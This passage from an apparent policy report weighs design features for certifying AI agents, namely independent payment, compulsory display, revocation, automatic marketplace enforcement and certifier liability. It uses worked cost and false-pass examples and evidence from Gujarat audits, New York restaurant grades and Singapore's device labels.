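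| Automatic enforcement | Lowers *f2* without anyone having to notice | Small laboratory studies of browser blocking, and long use | Honest makers without a mark lose access |
| Certifier liability | Gives certifiers a reason to lower *b* | Reasoning only | Higher fees, and fewer certifiers willing to assess unusual products |

Independent payment and back-checks have the strongest support. The Gujarat package cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on cleaner equipment. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300, although that figure depends on uncertain estimates of the damage from pollution. Assessing an AI agent may cost far more than sampling waste water, particularly if an assessor needs weeks to understand how a customer uses it. For complex audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for several years at a time, which saves money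 but gives the auditor longer to grow friendly with the client.

Compulsory display is expensive because it covers everyone. Introducing restaurant grades added $3.2 million, or about 19%, to New York City's food-safety budget. Singapore limits the expense by making its label compulsory only for routers. A government could do the same with AI agents, for example by starting with those that can make payments.

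The value of revocation depends on how soon someone discovers a problem. Suppose an unsafe agent obtains a one-year certificate, a customer reports the fault after 60 days, and the certifier withdraws the certificate 5 days later. If buyers' software checks the register every day, the false pass lasts about 65 days instead of 365. A scheme with a false-pass rate of 50% would then do about as much harm as one with a rate of 9% and no revocation. But revocation would hardly hinder a fraudster who planned to disappear within a month. Certifiers would also need to guard against false complaints, since a rival could use one to get an honest vendor suspended.

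With automatic enforcement, a marketplace's software refuses every agent without a valid certificate. Deceivers without a certificate can then fool nobody there, so *f2* falls to zero. In the earlier example, the tolerable false-pass rate rises to 40%, compared with 25% when buyers are wary and zero when they are inattentive. The real gain would be smaller if the rejected deceivers moved to another marketplace. If only 20% of honest vendors had certificates, the software would also turn away the other 80%. Whoever controls the software also gains a great deal of power. Google, for example, runs its own certificate authority, so when it drops an issuer from Chrome, it is also dropping a competitor.

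Liability would make carelessness more expensive for certifiers. Suppose a thorough test costs a certifier an extra $5,000, and one applicant in 50 has a flaw that only this test would find and that would cost customers $1 million. A certifier liable for such losses would expect to pay $20,000 in damages per applicant if it skipped the test, so it would run it. If customers could trace only one loss in ten back to the certifier, the expected damages would fall to $2,000 and skipping the test would be cheaper. The closest evidence on liability comes from the accuracy bonus in Gujarat, which rewarded auditors for good work but did not make them pay for the damage their mistakes caused.

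Most of these features are harder on small developers than on large ones. A $20,000 assessment costs a start-up with $200,000 in sales 10% of its revenue, but costs a company with $100 million in sales only 0.02%. Singapore waived its application fees until October 2021, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore told a NIST workshop. It also has agreements with five other countries to recognise each other's labels, so a manufacturer can avoid paying for two sets of tests. Under the latest, Singapore and Japan have accepted each other's labels since June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore and Japan launch mutual recognition of IoT cybersecurity labels* (2026).

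A central fund for AI assessments could go further by charging each developer in proportion to its sales. The lower fees for start-ups would help dishonest ones as well as honest ones, but that matters little if the assessment is strict and the certifier limits how often an applicant may try.
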